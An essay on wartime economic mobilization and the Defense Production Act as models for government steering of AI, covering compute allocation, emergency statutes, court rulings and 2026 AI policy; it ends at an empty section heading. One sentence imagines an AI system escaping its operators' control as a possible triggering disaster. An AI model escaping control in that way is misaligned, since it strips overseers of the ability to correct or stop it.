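# Wartime economic mobilization and what it can teach about state steering of an AI transition

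## What wartime mobilization was, and why it is compared with an AI transition

Wartime economic mobilization is the shift of a country's factories, materials and workers to war production under government direction. In the Second World War the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia did this on a very large scale. Their governments decided which civilian goods industry could make, who got steel and copper, what shops could charge and, to varying degrees, where people worked. Most firms stayed in private hands. Most businesses and unions accepted the controls, sometimes grudgingly, and the governments lifted most of them after the war. Some people who expect an AI transition, a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the economy and the state very quickly, now look to that episode for quite different kinds of guidance.

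### The problem a war economy has to solve

A government that enters a major war suddenly wants a large share of everything the country produces, but most of the inputs are already in use. The steel it needs for tanks is going into cars and refrigerators, and the machinists who could make guns have other jobs. Having plenty of steel and machinists is therefore not enough. In *The economics of World War II*, the economic historian Harrison includes both each country's resources and the institutions and policies that mobilized them among the economic factors in the war.

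The simplest way for a government to get steel is to buy it, and this works well for a small order. For an enormous order, the government has to bid until car makers and builders drop out. But war contracts pay wages and profits, which give the car makers' customers more money to spend, so the car makers raise their own bids. The price climbs, the government pays the higher price on every ton it buys, and if it borrows to do so, the borrowed money becomes income that can be spent in the next round of bidding.

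The American and British governments both borrowed heavily. US federal receipts peaked at 20.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1944, while federal outlays reached 42.7 percent, according to the *Introduction to the Historical Tables* of the US budget. In Britain, taxes rose to 39 percent of GDP and spending to 62 percent, according to *300 years of UK public finance data* from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster.

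If the government taxed people heavily enough instead of borrowing, they would stop competing with it for steel, and it could buy what it wanted at market prices. This is a serious alternative, but the legislature would have to be willing to tax away something like half of national income at short notice, and other problems would remain. Producers respond slowly to higher prices if they doubt those prices will last. Nobody builds an aluminium smelter for a war that may end before the smelter opens. A shortage of one part, such as propellers for bombers, can also idle a whole assembly line long before a higher price increases the supply of that part.

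A government's own departments can bid against each other. In the First World War, the American War and Navy Departments competed to place contracts with the same firms. Socialist Project's *System Change, Class War, and the WW2 Economic Conversion Experience*, a left-wing history of American mobilization, blames the shortages and rising prices of that time on their uncoordinated buying.

Letting price alone decide who gets tyres and meat is also unfair, because poorer families go without while the government is asking them to send their sons to fight.

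### How large it was, and how fast

The Socialist Project history says US military spending rose from 1.6 percent of GDP in 1940 to 32.2 percent in 1943. The 1940 figure is about right for the last months before rearmament, but the 1943 figure almost certainly belongs to 1942. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026) puts all federal purchases, military and civilian, at 44.1 percent of GDP in 1943. If only 32.2 points of that were military, civilian departments would have bought about 12 percent of GDP in the middle of the war, nearly twice what the whole federal government, including the military, bought in 1940. In 1942 federal purchases were 34.2 percent of GDP, so a military share of 32.2 percent would leave a plausible 2 percent for civilian departments.

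Comparative tables by economic historians agree, with 31 percent for 1942 and 42 percent for both 1943 and 1944. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) gives a lower figure for total defence, 37.5 percent in the peak year, which it lists as 1945. Part of the gap is probably because federal budget years then ran from July to June. About two-fifths of the economy is a fair summary. The table shows the federal share of GDP beside the dollar amounts for defence alone, which come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* (2025).

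| Year | All US federal purchases, % of GDP | US defence purchases, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 1940 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 1941 | 14.8 | 15.4 |
| 1942 | 34.2 | 53.5 |
| 1943 | 44.1 | 86.8 |
| 1944 | 44.6 | 97.3 |
| 1945 | 38.3 | 84.8 |
| 1946 | 14.1 | 28.0 |
| 1947 | 10.3 | 21.1 |

Defence purchases grew about 35-fold in four years, not adjusted for inflation, and then fell by two-thirds the next year. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending* puts the total for 1940 to 1945 at a little over $5 trillion in 2019 dollars. The increases for Korea, Vietnam and the wars after 2001 were small by comparison. Even after the postwar fall, federal purchases stayed above their 1940 share of GDP until 1998.

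The American economy did not have to take all of this out of civilian use, because it had room to grow. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, reports that national output rose by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, and that five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941. If output in 1939 is set at 100, the federal government took 6.7 and left 93.3 for everybody else. In 1944 output was 152 and the government took 44.6 percent of it, leaving about 84. By this rough arithmetic, the rest of the country had a tenth less, which is a real cut but a far smaller one than might be expected from the government's share. Gropman adds that American consumer spending rose, which happened in no other country at war, so the cuts must have fallen mostly on things like new houses and civilian machinery.

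He also thinks mobilization was too slow, and that a better organised effort could have produced more munitions sooner and perhaps shortened the war. The government set up its first body to study mobilization in August 1939 but did not set up its last supervisory agency until May 1943.

Britain started earlier and went further. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* puts defence spending at 2.8 percent of national income in the financial year 1934–35 and 7.7 percent in 1938–39. Hansard (1953) records a minister giving the House of Commons a similar figure for 1938–39, about 7½ percent. Spending then rose steeply, from 15 percent of GDP in 1939 to 44 percent in 1940, according to the comparative tables. When government spending peaked in 1944–45, the OBR attributes 80 percent of it to defence, or about half of national output. Defence had fallen to 12 percent of national output by 1952–53,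 even though Britain was rearming during the Korean War. Government debt, which had reached 249 percent of GDP by the end of the war, shrank more slowly.

### The tools

Governments used a fairly small set of instruments to move this much output, and most of them have technical names.

A *priority rating* is a government mark on an order that obliges the supplier to fill it before lower-rated orders. Ratings determine which orders are filled first but don't reduce the number waiting, and if officials give too many orders the top rating, it no longer does much to separate urgent orders from the rest. *Allocation* goes further by giving each user a fixed quantity of a scarce input. The best-known American example is the *Controlled Materials Plan* (CMP), a 1943 system that rationed steel, copper and aluminium among government programmes. Under it, a *claimant agency*, a government body such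 as a military department, requested a share of the metals on behalf of its contractors.

A *limitation order* restricted or banned production of a civilian good to free metal and workers for war production. A *price ceiling* is a legal maximum price. Because a ceiling on a scarce good leaves buyers wanting more than is available, governments often added rationing to decide who got it. Governments also directed labour, through methods ranging from persuasion to legal orders. Businesses got contracts, profits and new plants at public expense.

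*Decontrol* is the removal of these measures after the war. A legislature can prepare for it with a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Some wartime production powers remain, though, because the *Defense Production Act* (DPA), a US law of 1950, still gives them to the president.

### What there would be to control in AI

An AI model is a program that a company builds by *training* it, which means adjusting a very large number of internal settings until the program does well on examples. The company then runs the finished model to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Both steps use *compute*, or computing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Frontier AI companies*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. *Deployment* means making a model available for use, either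 by selling it to customers or by using it inside the company, so a company that has released nothing may still have deployed a very strong model among its own staff.

Compute is the obvious candidate for the role steel played in wartime mobilization, because it is physical and scarce, and every AI project competes for it. It also requires other scarce resources, including electricity and grid connections. In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham reports that modern AI processors draw 700 to 1,200 watts each, against 150 to 200 for an ordinary server chip, and that a new data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in some places. A government can't remove that wait simply by paying chip makers more.

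### Who makes the comparison, and what they want from it

Pham's essay is one example of the case for speed. He wants the United States to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental work, before China does, and his model is the "arsenal of democracy" of the 1940s. He notes that Roosevelt put industry executives in charge of war production, financed new plants and guaranteed purchases rather than nationalizing Detroit's car factories. Following this model, Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium with a federal charter and a board on which private companies hold the majority. It would speed up energy permits and grid connections, allocate access to government computers, and pay for research that no single firm has reason to fund. It could not sell AGI products, and it would lapse every five years unless Congress renewed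 it.

Pham answers the standard objections, above all that firms will turn such a programme to their own benefit, with audits, competitive contracts and the five-year limit. Oddly, he keeps little of the wartime system. The War Production Board, the main American agency from 1942, could order a manufacturer to stop making something. Pham's consortium has money, permits and coordination, but no power to ban or requisition anything. It is much more like SEMATECH, the 1987 semiconductor consortium he also cites, which chip companies and the Defense Department funded equally. If he is right that the consortium would be enough, the lesson of the 1940s is about public finance and organisation, not compulsory controls.

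Others in the same camp prefer the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses national laboratories and supercomputers for AI for science, and described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, went further and forecast a government project that would absorb the leading AI companies.

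Some writers think that forecast is wrong and instead predict *soft nationalization*, though they do not recommend it. They argue that the companies are too large and too entangled with the rest of the technology industry for Washington to buy or seize, and that it does not need to. It can take control a step at a time, starting with reporting rules, then adding resident inspectors, approval of important customers, licences for large training runs, and perhaps seats on the board. One model they cite is the War Industries Board, the American coordinating agency of the First World War. On this view, wartime history is useful because it shows how much a government can direct while owning very little. But their forecast is about politics, and wartime precedent cannot show that a peacetime government would keep adding controls.

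People who want the state to be able to slow or steer AI use the analogy differently. Their proposals include a cap on the compute a company may use for one training run, official approval before release, and limits on particular uses. The climate movement had already used the war economy in this way. The Socialist Project history draws on it to plan, among other things, the closing or shrinking of fossil-fuel industries, but warns that corporate leaders dominated the wartime agencies and pushed the unions aside. That warning matters to anyone who hopes to restrain a powerful industry with wartime methods, because industry supplied many of the wartime officials.

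### Raising output and restraining it

The overriding purpose of wartime controls was to increase weapons production. Even a ban on making refrigerators was meant to free steel and workers for the war, and a factory that lost its household customers could often get a military contract instead. By contrast, many AI proposals, such as forbidding a very large training run or holding back a model for three months, aim mainly to prevent or delay something, though they may also free some chips.

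A company under such a rule gets no government orders to replace the work it gives up, so one of the main reasons companies consented in wartime is missing. It is also harder to tell whether the rule works, because nobody can count the accidents a delay prevented the way officials in 1943 could count aircraft. Foreign competition is another difference. The steel that Americans went without strengthened their own army, but if an American company forgoes a training run, a Chinese company may get ahead. The soft-nationalization writers therefore expect Washington not to slow frontier development without an agreement that includes China.

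Wartime allocation and restraint of AI can overlap. A government that reserved a tenth of the country's compute for medical research or for testing the safety of new models would be allocating resources as wartime governments did, which would also restrain commercial AI. Whether a wartime tool carries over may therefore depend less on whether the proposal is for or against AI than on whether the government has another use for the chips. Without one, controls modeled on the closest wartime precedents would lack much of what made those precedents tolerable to the firms subject to them.

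## How governments obtained the power to direct the economy

Before a government can ration steel or stop car production, it needs legal authority to give orders to firms that have done nothing wrong. Britain's government obtained almost unlimited authority to do so in one afternoon in May 1940. The American government obtained its powers gradually over more than two years, many of them before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

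### Britain, Canada and Australia

The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act of August 1939 let British ministers govern by regulation but ruled out industrial conscription. On 10 May 1940, more than eight months into the war, Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, and Winston Churchill formed a coalition with the Labour Party. By 20 May German tanks had reached the Channel. Two days later, at 3.36 in the afternoon, Labour's leader, Clement Attlee, opened the Commons debate on a two-clause bill to extend the 1939 powers. The Lords received it at 5.33, and it became law the same day. The bill's passage took about three hours, according to the United Press Association's *Using Resources*.

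The bill let the government make regulations requiring people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at its disposal. Attlee explained that the Minister of Labour could direct anyone to do any work at the normal pay for it (Hansard, 1940). He said the government would take control of some munitions firms and tax their excess profits at 100 percent. In the Lords, according to Hansard, the government added that it could force an unwilling management to keep its business running. Parliament could annul any regulation, and the powers lapsed after a year unless Parliament renewed them.

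The few critics made some good points. James Maxton, a left-wing Glasgow member, noticed that Attlee was precise about moving workers but vague about taking property. The Conservative Herbert Williams pointed out that junior officials would give most of the orders. He said the army had requisitioned 160 buses and similar vehicles four days earlier, and 100 were already under repair. Maxton did not force a vote because he did not want to show how small the opposition was.

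The law was so broad that *Time* joked that the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, could now send the Archbishop of Canterbury to Sussex to dig trenches. But a government can hold a power for a long time before using it, so the law's breadth does not show how much the government used it. UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940* notes that some historians regard the Act as a symbolic gesture, meant mainly to intimidate the enemy. That seems too dismissive, since the Act removed the ban on industrial conscription and Bevin's later labour orders depended on the Act.

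Canada's War Measures Act of 1914 already let the cabinet rule by order once it proclaimed a state of war, which it did in September 1939. In June 1940 the Canadian parliament added a law on persons, services and property much like Britain's, and Australia widened its National Security Act in the same month. The Australian Hansard (1940) records a speaker telling the House of Representatives that the extent of the powers could be measured only by "the greatness of the emergency". Both laws excluded compulsory military service overseas. The British, Canadian and Australian parliaments passed nearly the same law within about a month, all because France was collapsing.

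### The American agencies

The United States was at peace, and Roosevelt could not have got such a bill through Congress. As late as August 1941, the House extended the military draft by only one vote. Roosevelt instead worked through a series of agencies, each set up because the previous one had disappointed. The National Archives' *Records of the War Production Board* gives their dates.

The War Resources Board lasted from August to November 1939. Its members, mostly businessmen, reviewed and endorsed most of the army's plan for a war economy, which would have put one administrator in charge of the whole effort. But no member came from a union or a farm organisation, and critics called the plan a scheme to drag the country into war and hand the economy to the military. Roosevelt dissolved the board and kept its report secret.

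In May 1940, as France was falling, Roosevelt created the National Defense Advisory Commission under a 1916 law that Congress had never repealed, so he needed no vote. This time labour, farmers and consumers all had seats, but the commission had no chairman and no power to decide anything. Gropman notes, for example, that Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but nobody told the commission which kinds.

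The Office of Production Management followed in January 1941 under two heads, William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996) reports that Roosevelt insisted the country had no need of a "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat". He also kept creating rivals to the office. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran a separate office for prices and civilian supply, ordered a cut in car production. The industrialists at the Office of Production Management objected that the decision was theirs, and Roosevelt settled the quarrel by giving them the civilian supply work. In August he added the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board. Its executive director, Donald Nelson of the retailer Sears, gave instructions to the Office of Production Management while also working under Knudsen.

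Historians disagree about how much of this was Roosevelt's fault. Gropman quotes Robert Cuff's view that Roosevelt had little choice, because he had to win an election, hold a divided country together and bargain with industrialists who disliked him. Paul Koistinen blames Roosevelt's management and the special interests of industry and the military. Businessmen were also cautious because the boom and bust of the First World War had hurt them. Cuff's account explains why Roosevelt dropped the 1939 plan better than it explains why he put Nelson both above and below Knudsen.

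These weak agencies still did a good deal before the country entered the war. The advisory commission devised a tax break that let firms write off new munitions plants over five years, and the Senate Finance Committee approved it by 11 votes to 10. In March 1941 the Office of Production Management ordered aluminium producers to put defence orders first, and it soon extended similar controls to copper, steel and rubber. By November 1941, according to the office's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942), 97.5 percent of the copper it was allocating went to orders with high priority ratings. At that rate, only 44,000 tons would have remained for everything else in 1942. The country had used about a million tons in 1940. Some of the rated orders were for essential civilian uses, so the shortage for households was smaller than these figures imply.

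### What the statutes allowed

Congress had passed much of the necessary law by then too. An act of June 1940, widened in May 1941, covered priority ratings and allocation, and an act of October 1941 let the president requisition property needed for defence. The main wartime statutes were these:

| Statute | What it allowed | Original expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Training and Service Act, September 1940 | Compulsory military orders to firms; seizure of plants that refused | 15 May 1945 |
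| First War Powers Act, December 1941 | Moving functions between agencies; signing war contracts outside normal contract law | Six months after the war |
| Emergency Price Control Act, January 1942 | Legal ceilings on prices and rents | 30 June 1943 |
| Second War Powers Act, March 1942 | Priority ratings and allocation, with inspections and criminal penalties; faster acquisition of land and plants | 31 December 1944 |
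| Stabilization Act, October 1942 | Holding prices, wages and salaries near their level of mid-September 1942 | 30 June 1944 |

The law that set up the draft also contained the harshest power over industry. Under U.S. Congress' *Selective Training and Service Act* (1940), the army or navy could order goods from any firm that made or could make them, and the order took precedence over all the firm's other work. If the firm refused, or held out for more than the army or navy thought reasonable, the government could take over the plant, and the person in charge of the firm faced up to three years in prison. The government had to pay fair compensation, but it set the terms first. The act became law fifteen months before Pearl Harbor. Because it also made young men liable for compulsory service, it would have been hard to argue that factories should be exempt.

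The priorities section of the Second War Powers Act (U.S. Congress, 1942) let the president allocate any material or facility however he thought necessary if defence needs were going to cause a shortage of it. Officials could inspect a company's books and premises, and a wilful violation could bring a year in prison. The section also protected any firm that broke a private contract in order to obey. A modern law for allocating compute would need a similar clause, because a cloud company that gave its chips to a government project would break its contracts with other customers.

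The president could end the First and Second War Powers Acts early, and Congress could do the same by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. The *First War Powers Act, 1941* also required agencies to return to their old functions afterwards, but its title on foreign-owned property had no end date and applied in any national emergency the president declared. Congress could not safely rely on a concurrent resolution today, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel executive action without presenting its decision to the president, who may veto it. A fixed expiry date is therefore more important now than it was in 1942. Even so, the wartime expiry dates did not guarantee an end to the powers, because Congress kept extending them. Truman told Congress that the broad allocation powers would no longer be needed after March 1947.

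### What Pearl Harbor changed

Much of the law already existed, so the attack of 7 December 1941 mattered mostly because it changed what people would tolerate. Congress passed the First War Powers Act eleven days later. In January 1942 Roosevelt finally put one man in charge of an agency with real authority by making Nelson chairman of the War Production Board, whose other members could only advise him. The last civilian car of the war came off the line on 10 February. Manufacturers who had resisted conversion for eighteen months now accepted it, and the government began paying for most new factories.

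The attack did not end the rivalries. Within a few months Nelson let the army and navy keep placing their own contracts without his approval. A Senate committee under Harry Truman thought this was the main cause of his troubles. Gropman doubts that he could have won a fight with the services in wartime, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff add that his board lacked the staff to check so many contracts. They are probably right, because a new agency can get legal powers faster than it can hire thousands of competent officials.

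Between the wars, army planners surveyed thousands of factories to find out what each could make, and this turned out to be the most useful preparation. The mobilization plans they wrote went unused, but more than 90 percent of the army's negotiated ordnance contracts went to firms on the planners' lists.

### The courts

The controls had been in force for about two years by the time the main challenges reached the Supreme Court. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), two Boston meat dealers appealed their convictions for selling beef above the ceiling price. They argued that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the price administrator. They also objected that the trial court would not let them dispute the ceiling, because the Act sent such disputes to a special court and set a deadline for raising them. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The majority thought Congress had given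 the administrator enough guidance by stating its purpose and requiring prices to be fair and equitable. Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that these standards were too loose to limit the administrator.

*Steuart v. Bowles* (1944) concerned a fuel-oil dealer in Washington who had delivered oil without collecting ration coupons. Officials barred the dealer from receiving any oil for a year, a penalty the statute did not mention. The Supreme Court allowed it, reasoning that the power to allocate a scarce good includes the power to withhold it from someone who misuses it, as long as the aim is to protect the supply and not to punish.

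Judges sometimes objected. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the government defended its seizure of a mail-order retailer that had defied the War Labor Board for more than two years. A federal district judge in Illinois ruled that the seizure law covered production, not shops. An appeals court reversed him that summer, shortly after Germany surrendered.

The wartime rulings are a weak guide to how courts would treat AI controls outside a war. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let Truman seize the steel mills without a statute, although American troops were fighting in Korea. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Courts might still uphold a vague grant of power like the one in 1942 if Congress passed it in an obvious emergency. An AI agency relying on an old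 law written for another purpose would be more likely to lose in court.

### What could play the part of the shock for AI

The United States in late 2026 looks more like it did in 1940 than in 1942. Most adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October. In November voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged afterwards that AI had decided few races but that strong legislation had become much more likely. As of early December, members of Congress had made three main proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None was law, and any bill would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

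The executive branch has used existing laws, as Roosevelt did in 1940. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress wrote to govern sales abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Relying on existing laws gets quick results, but a company has a better chance of overturning such an action in court than of overturning a new statute.

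The nearest equivalent to Pearl Harbor would be a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. It would probably lead to controls much like those of 1942, with military users getting priority for compute. It would also make available the seizure power of 1940, which the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* still contains for use "in time of war or when war is imminent". But a war would be a bad time to slow AI down, because each side would want more of it.

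A disaster caused by AI, such as an attack that shut down hospitals or a system that escaped its operators' control, would push towards restraint instead. But the company, its customer and a foreign government might spend months blaming one another, whereas Americans knew within hours who had bombed Pearl Harbor. Some people would also conclude that the country needed better AI for defence. Mass unemployment would be even harder to use as a trigger because it has no single date.

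Powers over AI could also come too late. Two oceans protected the United States during the nineteen months between the fall of France in June 1940 and the creation of the War Production Board. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills now before Congress, would take eighteen months to come into force. If a disaster came first, officials would have to find out which companies ran which models while trying to contain it.

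That is a reason to do some of the work early, and the factory surveys suggest starting with a record of who has large amounts of compute and a staff able to read it. Anything stronger raises Maxton's worry about the British bill, that ministers would use a time when people "get nervy" to take away liberties unnecessarily. Congress could answer part of that worry by writing the powers in advance and making them depend on its own vote after a defined event, but it would have to define the event before anyone had seen one.

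## Emergency production powers today and their use on AI companies

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War, still lets the president put government orders ahead of every other customer's. The president alone decides when national defence requires this, without needing a vote of Congress or a specific triggering event. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act to make AI companies report their safety tests, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a much stronger part of it on Anthropic.

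### Korea: mobilization without total war

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Americans remembered the shortages of 1942 and rushed to buy sugar, tyres and nylon stockings, and by the following February consumer prices had risen about 8 percent. In July 1950 Truman asked Congress for powers over materials, production loans and credit. Congress added control of prices and wages, which he had not requested. The resulting Defense Production Act had seven titles, four of which are no longer in force.

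| Title | Power in 1950 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority ratings and allocation | In force, with an expiry date |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans and purchases to expand output | In force, with an expiry date |
| IV | Price and wage ceilings | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Limits on consumer and property credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
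| VII | Definitions, demands for information, agreements with industry | Mostly in force, with an expiry date |

Truman did not use the price powers until Chinese troops drove the American army out of North Korea that winter. He declared a national emergency in December, and on 26 January 1951 his officials froze most prices and wages. In July they brought back the Controlled Materials Plan to ration metals.

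During the Korean War, US defence spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1950 to about 14 percent in 1953, roughly a third of its 1944 share. This was a small enough share that the government could take what it needed and leave most of the civilian economy running. American car makers built about 6.7 million cars in 1950 and still built 4.3 million in 1952, whereas in 1942 they had stopped altogether. The Korean War is therefore a closer precedent than the mobilization of 1942 for a government that wants part of the country's compute and intends to leave the rest to the market.

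Prices rose by less than 5 percent in the two years after the freeze. The controls were not the only reason, because the panic buying had ended, Congress had raised taxes steeply, and the Federal Reserve stopped holding down interest rates in March 1951.

The unions were less patient than they had been in the Second World War. The new wage board had equal numbers of union, business and public members, and in February 1951 the business and public members outvoted the unions to limit most raises to 10 percent above the level of January 1950. Prices had already risen nearly that much. The union members walked out, and by the end of the month union officials had left all the mobilization agencies. Truman won them back that spring with a larger board that could also recommend settlements in labour disputes. A limited war probably makes a wage ceiling harder to defend, since workers can see full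 shops and companies profiting from civilian trade.

### The steel seizure

The new board's role in disputes soon got Truman into trouble. The steelworkers' contract ran out at the end of 1951, and the union put off a strike for 99 days while the board considered the case. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise of 17.5 cents an hour, in stages, along with other benefits. The steel companies would not pay it unless they could charge about $12 a ton more, and price officials refused to allow that. On 8 April, a few hours before the strike was due, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills.

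Truman had legal ways to act. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 let a president seek a court order delaying a strike for 80 days, but he had vetoed that law and argued that the union had already waited longer than that. Title II of the DPA let the government requisition property, but the government's lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". They relied instead on the president's general powers under the Constitution.

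In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Black wrote that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The mills went back to their owners, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days. The settlement gave them somewhat less than the board had recommended and let the companies raise prices by $5.20 a ton.

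Lawyers now quote Justice Jackson's concurring opinion more than Black's. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided. A president who invokes the DPA claims the strongest position, so any dispute is about how much the Act authorises.

Eisenhower ended the wage and price controls within about two months of taking office in January 1953. By the end of June, a few weeks before the Korean armistice, Congress had let the powers over requisition, prices, wages, labour disputes and credit lapse. It renewed the rest, so the Pentagon could still have its orders filled first and pay firms to build capacity.

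### What the Act allows now

Title I lets a president require any firm capable of filling an order to accept it and fill it before its other orders, if he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under the Commerce Department's regulations, these rated orders are marked DO or the higher-priority DX, and a contractor passes its rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon routinely places rated orders, about 300,000 a year by the usual estimate, nearly all with firms that accept them willingly.

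The power to allocate is broader, and officials use it much less often. Under the same regulations, they can make a firm reserve capacity for government orders, limit how much of a material anyone may use for a given purpose, or order a firm to take or refrain from an action. The law firm Jones Walker describes this power as largely untested since the Korean War.

Before a president can use Title I to control civilian distribution, he must find that the material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this test as a condition on Title I as a whole, but the section that contains it restricts only control of "the general distribution of any material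 in the civilian market". On that wording, the president would need to find scarcity before dividing up the country's AI chips, but not before placing a rated order with one AI company. Cloud computing is a harder case. The test refers only to materials, while the power itself also covers services and facilities, so a government lawyer could argue that rented compute is a service or facility and falls outside the test.

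Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases, promises to purchase, and subsidies. Congress has given DPA programmes at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 budget year, most of it for the pandemic, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for the 2027 budget year. In 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earths miner, although the Act does not mention buying shares. In April 2026 Trump invoked Title III for natural gas and other energy projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money going to a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Title III spending above $50 million on a single shortage needs an act of Congress, but presidents regularly use their power to waive that rule.

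Title VII defines the act's terms, including "national defense", which covers energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as weapons. The title also lets the president demand information from any business, the only DPA power yet used on AI models.

A government can have emergency production powers but lack the people to use them. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to obtain and distribute medical supplies, and it later acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff to do this properly. The War Production Board had the same problem in 1942.

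### The expiry date

Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In the past forty years it has let the main powers lapse twice. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush relied on other statutes instead, including descendants of the 1940 draft law's power over factories. A sunset clause limits a president less than it seems to if older laws grant some of the same powers.

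The second lapse began after 30 September 2025. In November Congress revived the powers until 30 January 2026, and in December the annual defence bill extended them to 30 September 2026. An August draft of a stopgap funding law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the law extended a technology fund and a cybersecurity law to the same day. The draft listed both alongside the DPA, so the DPA's extension very probably became law too.

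Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* on 7 December, four days before the deadline, that negotiators still had no funding deal. Lawmakers expected to publish versions of the funding and defence bills that day, and either bill could carry another extension.

Four provisions of the Act never expire. One forbids wage and price controls under the Act unless Congress authorises them by joint resolution. Another, like the 1942 law, protects a firm that breaks a private contract to obey a government order. The other two cover voluntary agreements among companies and the government's review of foreign investment.

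### The proposed reform

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, has sponsors from both parties and would renew the main powers until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. Most of the bill's changes concern Title III. Among other things, it would keep the government's stake in any company below 15 percent and deny Title III money to companies in which the president's close family owns a fifth or more.

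The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, would remove the words "or appropriate" from Title I, so that a rated order would have to be necessary. It would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential. It would also raise the maximum fine under Title I from $10,000 to $100,000. That is still trivial for a frontier AI company, though officers who wilfully disobey can also go to prison for up to a year.

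The most important change is a requirement that the powers address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service takes this to cover every use of Title I, but in the February text the requirement is in the clause on civilian distribution. Unless the committee moved it, a president could still send an AI company a rated order without a declared emergency. Even if the requirement did cover all of Title I, it would be a loose limit, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a document, and dozens are usually in force. Congress could tighten it by requiring its own vote to continue the powers after, say, 60 days.

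### Reports on safety tests, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 applied the DPA's information power to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans and how it protected the model's weights, the internal settings that anyone would need to copy it. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The army's factory surveys of the 1930s are a precedent for a record of compute holders, and this last requirement came close to creating one.

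Critics objected that Congress had meant the information power for surveys of industry's capacity to supply the military, not for continuing supervision of a new technology. The government could answer that it needs to know what a militarily useful model can do before planning around it. No court settled the matter. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

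A president can quickly end a reporting duty that rests on an executive order, but this one left a precedent. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the precedent makes it harder for a company to claim the DPA does not cover AI at all, though it does not make every demand lawful.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

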